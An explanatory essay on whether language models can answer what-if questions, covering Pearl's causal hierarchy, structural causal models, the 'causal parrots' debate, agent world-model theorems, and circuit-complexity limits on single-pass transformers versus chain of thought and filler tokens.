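# Whether language models can reason about what-if questions in a single shot, and what iteration changes

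## What does a what-if question ask, and what counts as single-shot?

A what-if question asks what would follow from a change, or what would have happened had some fact been different. Doctors ask such questions about treatments, firms about prices, and courts about blame. People now also ask large language models, the programs that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can answer in one go, or as part of a larger program that calls it many times, runs calculations for it and lets it try things out. How well it answers depends on which arrangement is used and which kind of what-if question it is given.

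### Three levels of causal question

The usual classification comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) separates association, intervention and counterfactual, and matches them to seeing, doing and imagining. His textbook chapter *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* uses one example to illustrate all three. A garden sprinkler runs mainly in spring and summer, and rain falls mainly in autumn and winter. Either can wet the pavement, which is usually slippery when wet.

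Association is what you can infer about one thing from seeing another. For example, a passer-by who notices that the sprinkler is off could conclude that it is probably autumn or winter, so it may well have rained, and the rain may have made the pavement slippery. The notation is P(Y | X), the probability of Y given that one observes X.

Intervention means setting a variable from outside. Suppose the passer-by switches the sprinkler off. The pavement now has one less source of water, but the sprinkler's position is no longer a clue to the season, because the passer-by chose it. The prediction about the pavement can therefore differ from the one the passer-by would make after only seeing that the sprinkler was off. Pearl writes P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y after someone sets X to x.

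A counterfactual is about a particular case that has already happened. For example, the sprinkler is on, but the pavement is not slippery. Would it have been slippery if the sprinkler had been off? Something must be cancelling the effect of the water, such as a plastic sheet over the pavement. The sheet would also have been there with the sprinkler off, so the answer is no. Reaching that answer requires using a fact about that particular day, the dry pavement, to infer something that nobody had mentioned.

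In ordinary English, "what if" can refer to either of the last two levels. "What if I take an aspirin?" is a question about an intervention, while "What if I had not taken it?", from someone whose headache has gone, is a counterfactual. Pearl points out that a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but the reverse does not hold.

### Structural causal models

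To compute answers at all three levels one needs a description of how the facts come about. A structural causal model supplies it as a set of equations. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define such a model by four ingredients:

- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables V that the model explains;
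- one function for each variable in V, which computes its value from its direct causes and from some of the background variables;
- a probability distribution over U.

Each equation is an assignment, so it has a direction. Rain makes the pavement wet, and rearranging the equation doesn't make wet pavement a cause of rain. To represent an intervention, one replaces the equation for the variable being changed with a constant and leaves every other equation alone.

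One of their worked examples shows how much the answers at different levels can differ. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the others, and doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients show. In the records, 74% of those who took the drug survive, against 32% of those who did not. If a health official gave the drug to everybody, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody got it. The drug looks good in the records because doctors mostly gave it to patients it helps. The same equations also imply a counterfactual, that only about 2% of the patients who went untreated and died would have lived had they taken the drug.

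That last figure comes from a procedure with three steps:

1. *Abduction.* Infer the hidden background factors of the case from what one observed.
2. *Intervention.* Replace the equation of the variable that the question changes. (Pearl's own name for this step is "action".)
3. *Prediction.* Run the changed model with the background factors from the first step.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats these steps as the definition of a counterfactual, not just one way to estimate it. It adds that the answer depends strongly on the details of the model, including how the background noise enters. The lower levels use only some of these steps. According to *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023), leaving out the intervention gives a question about association, and leaving out only the abduction gives a question about an intervention.

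A short program illustrates the steps. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on small functions with a hidden random value. One function draws a whole number r from 2 to 8. If the input x is above 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x when r is 5 or more. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose a run with x = 20 returned 23. What would the same run have returned with x = 10?

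The abduction step is to infer that r was 3, the only value that could have produced the output 23, since an r of 5 or more would have given at least 100. With x set to 10 and r kept at 3, the function returns −7. Someone who skips the abduction and runs the program again with x = 10 and a fresh r will get anything from −8 to −2. The researchers' training programs, however, take a remainder at the end, so several values of r can fit the same output, and the correct answer is then a set of numbers.

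If the question states that r was 3, no abduction is needed, and the question is about an intervention even if it still asks "what would have happened". Vashishtha and colleagues argue that many earlier tests of counterfactual reasoning in language models had this form, though they grant that some were meant to measure robustness and did not use "counterfactual" in the causal sense. A model can therefore score well on a test with "counterfactual" in its title without inferring anything hidden.

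The same substitution can happen outside text. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) considers systems that generate video of a road scene. The counterfactual is what would have happened if the car had acted differently while the other road users behaved as they did. The recording of what happened next contains information about those road users, for example that a pedestrian was about to step out. A system that uses only the earlier footage and the new action ignores this information, so it answers an easier question.

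Pearl's reading of "had it been different" keeps the background of the case fixed and breaks one equation. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) develops an alternative, in which the equations stay intact and the background must have differed. For example, if the sprinkler is on one summer day, we can ask whether it would have been raining had the sprinkler been off. On Pearl's reading, the rain does not change, because someone just switched the sprinkler off. On the backtracking reading, the sprinkler would have been off because it was winter, so it might well have been raining. People use both readings in conversation. The three steps follow Pearl's, and a test that doesn't specify which reading to use will mark some sensible answers as wrong.

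### Two worlds that pass the same trial

Now suppose that nobody knows the equations and we have only data, though of the best kind. Let X be a treatment (1 for treated, 0 for untreated), U a hidden trait, and Y recovery. X and U are independent fair coin flips.

In world 1, Y equals U, so the treatment has no effect. In world 2, Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1, so the treatment cures people without the trait and prevents recovery in people with it. The four combinations of X and U each have probability one quarter.

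| X (treatment) | U (hidden trait) | Y in world 1 | Y in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both worlds, half of the treated people recover and so do half of the untreated, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) is 0.5 for either value of x. Even a flawless randomised trial, whatever its size, gives the same result in both worlds.

Suppose a patient received the treatment and recovered, so X = 1 and Y = 1. Would this patient have recovered without it? In world 1, the recovery implies that U = 1, so the patient would certainly still recover with X set to 0. In world 2, it implies that U = 0, so the patient would certainly not recover with X set to 0. Mixtures of the two worlds fit the trial results equally well. If 30% of people follow the rule of world 2 and the rest follow world 1, half of each group still recovers, and the chance that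 this patient recovered because of the treatment is 30%.

The example adapts one from Pearl's textbook chapter, and Bareinboim and colleagues use a version of it to illustrate a general result about what we can determine from data. Some statisticians, including Philip Dawid, have concluded from such cases that counterfactual questions are metaphysics and that statisticians should drop them. Pearl replies in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* that these questions have testable content if we also assume that the hidden trait persists. We can then go back and treat the untreated patients who failed to recover. None of them will get better in world 1, and all of them will in world 2.

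This seems right, and it narrows the claim. The trial doesn't settle the counterfactual, but a further experiment can if the trait is stable and the patients can still be treated. When the outcome is death, as in Pearl's original example, nobody can repeat the experiment on the same patient, so the answer has to come from other patients and an assumption about how they resemble the one who died.

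### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program outside the network picks one of the likelier tokens and adds it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text, and this repeats until it produces a token that marks the end. Each run is one pass. The system may store intermediate results between passes to avoid repeating work, but it computed them from the same text, so the growing text is in effect its only memory from one pass to the next.

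Suppose someone describes world 2 to a model and asks whether the treated, recovered patient would have recovered untreated, yes or no. If the first token that comes out is "No", then the abduction, the intervention and the prediction all took place inside one pass through the layers. (Or none of them did, and the model hit on the right word by a shortcut, such as a memory of a similar puzzle. One correct word cannot distinguish the two.)

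The model might instead begin by writing "The patient was treated and recovered, so the trait must be 0." Every later pass then has that sentence in its input and can start from it. Writing out intermediate reasoning like this is called chain of thought. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes the computation behind each token as having constant depth, so a model that writes out steps gets more sequential computation than one that answers at once. Written reasoning is already a kind of iteration, because the same network runs hundreds or thousands of times and each run builds on the text from earlier runs.

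### Four settings behind one phrase

"Single-shot" can therefore mean different things, and it is easy to confuse with "one-shot prompting", which means putting one worked example in the prompt. Four settings need separate names.

In a *single pass*, the network runs once over the question and the next token is the answer. Telling a model not to reason first does not always produce a single pass, so an experiment on single-pass ability has to enforce one. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary instruction-following variant of a model with a variant tuned for reasoning. The ordinary variant stopped reasoning when the prompt told it to, but the reasoning variant continued, and the researchers had to intervene to stop it. A chat service may also hide the written reasoning, so a short visible reply is weak evidence that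 the model took only one pass.

In a *single response*, the model can write out its reasoning before it answers, but it receives no outside input after the question. It can work through the three steps in order and go back to correct itself, using only the question and its training. Most people get this kind of response when they type a question into a chatbot with its tools switched off.

The third setting is *repeated calls with tools but no new evidence*. A scaffold, which is a program around the model, calls the model several times, keeps its notes and passes it the results of tools such as a calculator or a code interpreter. To find the hidden r, the model could write a loop that tries every value from 2 to 8 and keeps those that give 23. The arithmetic is then exact, but the loop uses only information already in the question. A search engine does not belong in this setting because it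 can bring in facts that are in neither the question nor the model's training.

An *agent* is a model in a scaffold that lets it take actions and receive their results. It can change an input to a real system and observe what happens, so it can learn about interventions first-hand, as Pearl notes that children do when they play. This makes it different in kind from the other settings, because the levels of Pearl's hierarchy have nothing to do with computing power. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that if a system can represent questions only at one level, no amount of time or memory will let it draw conclusions at a higher one.

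If the question gives which of the two worlds the patient lives in, every setting has the information it needs, and the settings can differ only in whether they carry out the steps correctly. If the question gives only the trial results, a single pass, a long written response and a scaffold with solvers all lack the information to decide, and the best answer any of them can give is that the data leave the matter open. An agent could find out by treating the untreated patients who failed to recover, provided the trait had persisted. But an agent usually has extra passes, exact tools and the results of its actions, so its success on a what-if task does not by itself show which of the three was responsible.

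## Can a model trained on text learn what causes what?

A language model gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. During that stage it takes no actions, so its training data includes no results of its own actions. A well-known argument concludes that such a system cannot learn what causes what, because observations alone never determine the causes behind them. The argument rests on a sound theorem, but it is much less clear that the theorem applies to text.

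### What observations leave open

Two lamps, X and Y, are both on half of the time and both off the other half. This could happen in at least two ways. In the copying model, a fair coin sets lamp X, and a wire makes Y do whatever X does. In the hidden-coin model, a coin that nobody can see sets both lamps, and no wire connects them.

| | Copying model | Hidden-coin model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both lamps are on | 0.5 | 0.5 |
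| Chance that both lamps are off | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that Y is on when someone sees X on | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that Y is on when someone switches X on | 1 | 0.5 |

Someone who only watches the lamps gets the same records in both cases, however long they watch. But P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1 in the copying model and 0.5 in the hidden-coin model, because there the coin still determines Y when someone switches X on by hand.

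Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this predicament is the normal one, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. They say that a level of the hierarchy "collapses" to a lower one if the facts at the lower level fix all the facts at the higher. Intervention never collapses to association, because for any model that produced the observations, another model produces the same observations but gives a different result for some intervention. When the variables are correlated, they build this other model by using the hidden-coin trick on a larger scale. One hidden variable drives all the observed ones, so every correlation remains although no observed variable affects another. Counterfactuals do collapse to interventions in a few special models, but a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*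 (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a different notion of rarity, showing that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models.

A lack of correlation doesn't rule out a causal effect either. In one example from Bareinboim and colleagues, treatment and recovery are statistically independent in the records. Those records fit a model in which the treatment does not help, but they fit equally well with a model in which treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from the 50% expected with no treatment to 75%.

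All this concerns data with no assumptions added. Bareinboim and colleagues quote an adage of the field, "no causes-in, no causes-out". But if we know that nothing hidden affects both lamps and that Y never affects X, only the copying model is left. The second half of their chapter covers such inferences, which combine data with partial knowledge of the causes.

Pearl's earlier writing on deep learning suggests that a language model does not learn what causes what by training on text. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a passage in which he holds that a system stays at the level of association if it optimises some property of the observed data without reference to the world outside the data, however sophisticated the objective is.

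### Text that states causes

The drug described earlier looked good in hospital records because doctors mostly gave it to patients it helps. A program that learns only from those records cannot find out that treating everybody would lower survival. But if its training data also include a journal article reporting that 25% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients survived in a randomised trial, the program can give the right answer about the intervention just by learning which words follow which. The program only observes the article's text, as it does the records, but that text reports the result of an experiment.

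Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem and build their thesis on it. In their example, a person can learn that temperature falls with altitude by measuring both in many places and inferring the relationship, or by reading an encyclopedia article. They write that learning from the measurements is arguably what we mean by understanding, and that someone who merely reads the article lacks it.

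They define a *meta SCM* (structural causal model), whose variables carry causal facts about another model, so observing the meta model is enough to answer questions about interventions in the other. Their example starts from a real correlation of 0.79 between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. In a simplified version, a country is rich with probability 1/2, and each of the two quantities is high only if the country is rich and a separate fair coin comes up heads. The chance of many laureates is then 1/4 overall but 1/2 among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, so a naive reader of the data would expect more chocolate to help. The meta model's only variable has the causal diagram as its value, and that diagram has no arrow from chocolate to laureates. Anyone who sees it can conclude that forcing a country to eat more chocolate leaves the chance at 1/4.

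The thesis is a conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact occurred in its training data and giving that answer minimises the training error. On this view, such models are "causal parrots", which recite causal knowledge that people put into the text. They also pick up false statements from the same sources, which would explain why they are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

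Zečević and colleagues admit that they have not proved that models recite causal facts. A proof would have to identify the meta models behind the training text and show that the causal facts are the best answers by the training objective, and they consider both close to infeasible. They test instead whether models give correct answers at all. Some results fit recitation well. GPT-3 and two other models of its generation all answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. When the prompt instead presented this as what most people say and continued "but in reality", GPT-3 wrote that they weigh the same, so it had the correct fact, but whether it gave that fact depended on the wording.

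Another result fits the conjecture less well. The researchers wrote short chains of causes using the invented words Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and asked whether one thing caused another. Without worked examples, GPT-3 got none of these six questions right, but GPT-4 got all six. The questions stated the causal links, so they tested whether a model could use stated causes, not whether it could discover them. Still, the conjecture as worded requires the fact itself to have been in the training data, and GPT-4 is very unlikely to have read what Quabs cause. One could widen the conjecture to cover general patterns, such as "if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C", but a system that applies that pattern to new cases has learned a rule of causal reasoning, so "parrot" describes it poorly.

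Pearl has changed his mind about part of this. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), he tells his co-author Dana Mackenzie that ChatGPT made him reconsider his proof, because he had not allowed for training text that itself contains causal information. He thinks the hierarchy's restrictions no longer hold for systems trained on such text, since it can carry information from levels two and three. He had tried ChatGPT on his own example of a firing squad, in which two soldiers shoot on the captain's signal and either shot is enough to kill. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if one soldier had not fired. After some detours and further prompting, ChatGPT gave an answer that he graded A+.

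Pearl cautioned, though, that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own, and that you would have to prompt it again from scratch for a problem with the same structure about inoculations. In another interview, according to the summary *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, he called the output of language models a "salad of rumors", but had some hope that they may contribute to causal inference when combined with causal models. Text can contain the results of experiments, as Pearl conceded, and this holds as a matter of logic for every language model. His caution about ChatGPT is an empirical claim about a 2023 chatbot, and he reports no systematic test of it.

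Recitation can be useful, whether or not it amounts to understanding. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, found that language models produced correct causal arguments with high probability across a wide range of tasks and beat the best existing methods. Ordinary causal discovery algorithms search columns of numbers for statistical signs of which variable affects which, while a language model can also use the columns' labels. Given just the names "altitude" and "temperature", it can recall which affects which without any measurements. This no longer works if the columns are relabeled V1 and V2. Success on named variables is therefore evidence about what people have written, and only weak evidence about how the model would do with a relationship that nobody has described. Recall is also unreliable. Zečević and colleagues asked models to reproduce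 known causal diagrams, where remembering the facts would have been enough, and report that GPT-4 did as badly as the older models.

### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

Text also describes how people discover causes. Scientific papers report what the researchers changed, what happened and what they concluded, and programmers' accounts of debugging do much the same. Lampinen and colleagues point out that data from an experiment are still experimental, not observational, for someone who only reads the paper. They asked whether a system could learn from such records how to run its own experiments.

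Their simplest test used five variables, A to E, with causal links that changed from one episode to the next. In each episode, the player first had five steps to set variables and watch the others respond. Then it had to make one named variable as large as possible. An expert program played by setting each variable once, working out the links and choosing the best action. The learner was a neural network trained only to predict the expert's next action from recordings, without acting itself.

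The researchers removed every case in which D affected E, even indirectly, from the recordings. They then let the learner play episodes in which the strongest influence on E ran through D. A learner that had memorised which variables matter would ignore D, but this one earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best policy more closely than they matched any of four simpler strategies, two based on correlations and two on rules of thumb such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. In a version with ten variables, the learner also experimented on the five relevant ones, even when it had never seen anyone experiment on that combination.

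They tried something similar with a language model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which was trained only to predict text. In this game, an object earns a reward if it is the odd one out in colour, shape or texture, but only one of these features counts and the player isn't told which. The player can alter objects for a few trial rounds and must then choose one in a final round without altering anything. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features counted. Chinchilla could solve games in which the third feature counted, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning, and it did so most reliably with both. The researchers had picked the examples for how well they worked on the two familiar features, so the results show what the model could do with a very good prompt.

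Explanations can even teach a learner which feature earns a reward when finding out would otherwise take a controlled experiment. In another experiment, the rewarded object in training differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. Some learners also had to predict sentences explaining the reward in terms of shape, and others had to predict sentences about texture. When the researchers later separated the features, each group chose by the feature in its explanations.

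These results undermine the argument that a model cannot know how to do an experiment if it has only read about them, but they don't show that passive training is sufficient. The learners acquired a method from the recordings, but they got the facts about each new episode from experiments they ran during the test. In the five-variable game, only observing during the test was not enough. The causal structures were also small and had no feedback loops, and there were few possible experiments. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that also train by acting to do better.

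### When good performance requires a causal model

Pearl told Mackenzie that programs that learn by acting reach "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn from many games that one move wins more often than another. Without a causal model, though, it can't infer anything about a move it has never tried, or about the joint effect of two actions it has tried only separately. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved theorems that formalize this need for a causal model.

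Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision from partial information and receives a score. Somebody then intervenes on the environment's variables and tells the agent what changed. Suppose the agent still decides nearly as well as possible, without retraining, after every intervention in a large family. Then, for almost all such tasks, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities for everything that affects the score.

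For example, an agent that cannot see the lamps guesses whether Y is on and scores a point if it is right. It knows that with probability p someone forces Y off, and otherwise someone switches X on. In the copying model, Y is then on with probability 1 − p, so the best guess is "on" until p exceeds one half. In the hidden-coin model, the probability is (1 − p)/2, so the best guess becomes "off" as soon as p rises above zero. An outsider who varies p and notes the value at which the guess changes can calculate P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) without touching a lamp. The proof applies the same idea to whole networks of variables. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstructed network has errors in proportion to the shortfall and may miss weak causal links.

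The conditions are demanding because the agent has to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including ones it never observes, and its decision must leave the rest of the environment unchanged. The second condition suits a diagnosis but not a game of chess. Richens and Everitt expect that they can relax it, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, according to its title, does so. The recovered causal model can answer questions about interventions but generally not counterfactual ones.

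Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, treat agents that do change their surroundings. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, its rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. A world model here means the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. From the agent's behaviour alone one can estimate each P with an error no larger than

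√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error in the estimate is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and about 0.05 for goals of 201. The estimate is made by offering the agent either-or goals. A competent maintenance robot that may either repair a machine or fetch an engineer will start on whichever is likelier to succeed, so its choice provides some information about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that no such estimate is possible for agents that are good only at goals they must reach with their next action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result, as its title indicates, to environments that the agent sees only in part.

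Neither theorem shows that a given language model contains a causal model, because both apply only to agents that perform nearly as well as possible across the whole required range of interventions or goals. A high average benchmark score doesn't establish that a language model meets this condition. Even for an agent that does meet it, the theorems show only that an outsider could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices. They leave open whether the agent could describe that causal model when asked a what-if question.

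Richens and Everitt cite more direct evidence from a small network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match. The 2024 paper describes this representation as much like a causal model. The 2025 paper treats such findings separately, because a record of the current state does not by itself predict what an action would do.

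The theorems are more informative about when robustness is impossible. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data do not identify the causal model, no agent can learn it from them, so no agent can achieve the robustness either. This is the same limit that the hierarchy theorem sets, and it applies to any architecture.

### Repeated calls and new experiments

Suppose a scaffold gives a language model a million records of the two lamps and asks whether X controls Y. It then sends the answer back for criticism and asks again, repeating this a thousand times. Every record is as probable under the copying model as under the hidden-coin model, so the records don't change the odds between them, however many times the language model rereads them. The calls may well converge on one answer, but that agreement comes from the language model's prior assumptions, for example that lamps which go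 on together usually share a switch.

Repetition can still help when the model already contains the missing information. GPT-3 produced the fact about the feathers only in response to the right wording, and a scaffold that rephrases its questions might find such a wording. This improves recall, but it doesn't help with a pair of lamps that nobody has written about.

An agent that can reach the switch needs only a few trials to tell the two models apart. It switches X on and looks at Y. If Y is ever off, the copying model is wrong. Ten trials with Y on every time would make the copying model very probably right, because the hidden coin would produce that run only once in 1,024 attempts. But an agent that switches X on only when it has already seen that Y is on will find both lamps lit every time under either model, so it will learn no more than it did by watching.

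## What can a single pass through a model not compute?

An agent that never varies its switch lacks information that more computation can't supply. Other what-if questions give every equation, every starting value and the proposed change, so the model only has to calculate the answer. It can still fail to do so in a single pass, because a pass has a fixed number of layers and some calculations consist of steps that must be done one after another.

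### Depth and width

Most language models are transformers. In each layer, a transformer computes a list of numbers for every token, using the lists from the layer below for that token and the ones before it. The hardware can process all the tokens in a layer at the same time, so a longer prompt adds parallel computation but no more layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the depth of the network as a bound on the number of serial steps in one pass.

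Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a diagram of simple gates with no loops. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are, while a NOT gate swaps 0 and 1. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC0 (usually written TC⁰) is the class of yes-or-no problems that such circuits can solve when, as the input length n grows, the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and the depth does not grow at all. Roughly, these are the problems that a very large staff could solve in a fixed number of rounds, with everyone in a round working at once.

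TC0 includes counting, sorting, multiplication and division. Whether a lamp is on after a thousand presses of its button depends only on whether the number of presses was odd. Majority gates can count the presses all at once, so there is no need to track the lamp through each one.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (August 2026), gives the central result. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and no written steps can solve only problems in TC0, if the number of bits per stored number grows no faster than log n (which goes up by one each time n doubles). The proof involves building a small circuit for each operation in a layer and stacking these circuits. The circuits need majority gates because a transformer averages over many tokens. If the number of bits is fixed, the transformer can solve only problems in a smaller class, AC0, which has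 no majority gates and provably excludes even the lamp question. Li and colleagues regard fixed precision as the more realistic assumption, since real models use 16- or 32-bit numbers and round after every operation.

These results are about inputs of growing length. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that at any single length, a large enough circuit could store every answer in a table. So we can't use membership in TC0 to predict the length at which a particular model will start to fail.

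### A chain of shuffles

The standard example of a serial problem uses permutations of five objects, such as five cups in a row that somebody rearranges several times. Each rule in the table lists, for places 1 to 5 in order, the old place that each cup comes from.

| Shuffle | Rule | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 2 3 1 4 5 | B C A D E |
| 2 | 1 2 4 5 3 | B C D E A |
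| 3 | 5 2 3 4 1 | A C D E B |
| 4 | 1 3 2 4 5 | A D C E B |

The first two shuffles give B C D E A, but in the opposite order they would give B D A E C, so counting how often each shuffle occurs is not enough to determine the final arrangement.

There is a shortcut, though, which is to combine the shuffles in pairs. Shuffles 1 and 2 together amount to the single rule 2 3 4 5 1, and shuffles 3 and 4 to the rule 5 3 2 4 1. One can work out both rules at the same time and then combine them, which takes two rounds instead of four. A thousand shuffles would need ten rounds. The number of rounds grows very slowly, but a long enough sequence of shuffles still needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform.

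A method with a fixed number of rounds exists for four cups. For five, a theorem by the computer scientist David Barrington shows that the problem is as hard as any in NC1, the class that circuits with two-input gates can solve in about log n rounds. A method with a fixed number of rounds for five cups would therefore make TC0 equal to NC1. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it isn't even known whether TC0 equals P, the class of all problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of n. Besides the fixed-precision result, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites limits for transformers with several layers that don't rely on such conjectures. These limits depend on the product of the number of attention heads, the vector size and the precision.

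The conjecture by itself implies only that a fixed-depth method fails on some sequence of shuffles. He and colleagues show that random sequences are just as hard. They define the "ceiling" of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on it. Their version of the puzzle allows 60 of the 120 permutations, so a guess is right one time in 60. If a slightly stronger form of the conjecture holds, the ceiling for long random sequences is 1/60 plus a vanishing amount. The proof takes any hard sequence and inserts a random shuffle, followed by the one that undoes it, between each pair of neighbours. Each original shuffle is then merged with the inserted shuffles next to it, so that every shuffle in the new sequence looks random. The overall result is unchanged except for a known shuffle at each end, which one can undo. A circuit that beat chance on random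 sequences could therefore solve every sequence, by randomizing it many times in this way and comparing the answers.

Small networks trained on the puzzle behave roughly as the theory predicts. Li and colleagues trained transformers to compose permutations of five objects without writing anything down, and accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. They also gave these networks the intermediate results as extra training targets, so a lack of instruction doesn't explain the failure. In experiments by He and colleagues, each doubling of depth nearly quadrupled the number of shuffles a network could track, from about 8 with two layers to about 30 with four and about 110 with eight.

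On that evidence, a deep network should handle a short sequence, but the large language models tested in one study did not. He and colleagues described the puzzle in words, as rotations of an object, to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without written reasoning, no model got more than 3% right at any length from 4 to 16 rotations. The paper presents this as confirmation of the theory, but the confirmation is weak because the models did equally badly on a similar puzzle inside TC0, where the theory allows a perfect score. They more likely failed at four rotations because training had never taught them to solve such puzzles in one pass.

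### What written steps add

A model that writes down the row after each shuffle has to apply only one shuffle per pass. The next pass reads the written row as input and can use all the layers again. Li and colleagues generalize this with a construction in which each written token records the output of one gate of a circuit. To produce the next token, the model looks up the two earlier values that the next gate needs and combines them. A transformer of fixed depth can therefore imitate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens.

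How much computing power chain of thought adds depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked this out for several cases in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Counting, sorting |
| About log n | Little or nothing more | None known |
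| Proportional to n | All regular languages, and some other problems | The five cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Whether a network of one-way links has a route from one point to another |

A regular language is a yes-or-no problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once from start to end. Five cups have only 120 arrangements, so tracking them fits this description.

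Li and colleagues explain why a short chain of thought adds so little. If a model writes log n bits, it can produce only about n different chains. A wide circuit of fixed depth can check all of these in parallel, find the one the model would have written, and output its answer, so a chain this short does nothing that extra width couldn't do.

The positive results rely on an idealised form of attention (the operation that gathers information from other tokens) and on small changes to the usual architecture. The upper limits hold without these changes. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

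A transformer may also fail to learn a method that it can express. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study a task in which the input lists the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order and names a starting point. The model has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. Assuming again that TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth can do this reliably in one step at every length, but a single layer is enough if the model may write out each point along the way. The researchers also analysed training that rewards only correct final answers. A simplified transformer trained this way learned to follow the chain only if enough of the examples started near its end. Without those examples it learned practically nothing, even in exponential time.

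Experiments by He and colleagues show a similar gap between theory and practice. Networks trained to write down only every second result of the shuffles, every fourth, and so on did no better than chance. Only networks that wrote down every result solved the task. In theory, every second result should be enough, because the number of steps still grows in proportion to n and one pass can easily combine two shuffles.

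### Filler tokens and latent reasoning

A chain of thought gives a model both more passes and more tokens to work on. Filler tokens, which are symbols such as dots fixed in advance, can test whether the extra tokens are enough without the extra passes. Since no filler token depends on the result of an earlier one, the network can process them all at once, so they add width to the computation but not depth.

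Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that an idealised transformer of fixed depth, given a polynomial number of filler tokens, can solve every problem in TC0 and none outside it. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, find that this result holds under most modelling choices, including the width of the network, but depends on depth and on numerical precision, which determines whether the class is AC0 or TC0. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that filler enlarges what some transformers can express. Filler helps with problems that need a lot of room for computation, but it can't replace steps that build on one another.

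He and colleagues prove a corresponding statement about any model that already reasons in writing. If its chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain's contents, accuracy falls to the task's ceiling or below. Their small networks solved up to 128 shuffles perfectly with a chain. Accuracy was between 1.5% and 1.9% when filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the chain, compared with 1.7% for guessing. The theorem holds whether or not the chain is readable or accurately describes the reasoning. A separate theorem in the same paper shows that if a chain lifts accuracy above the ceiling, its tokens must build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input.

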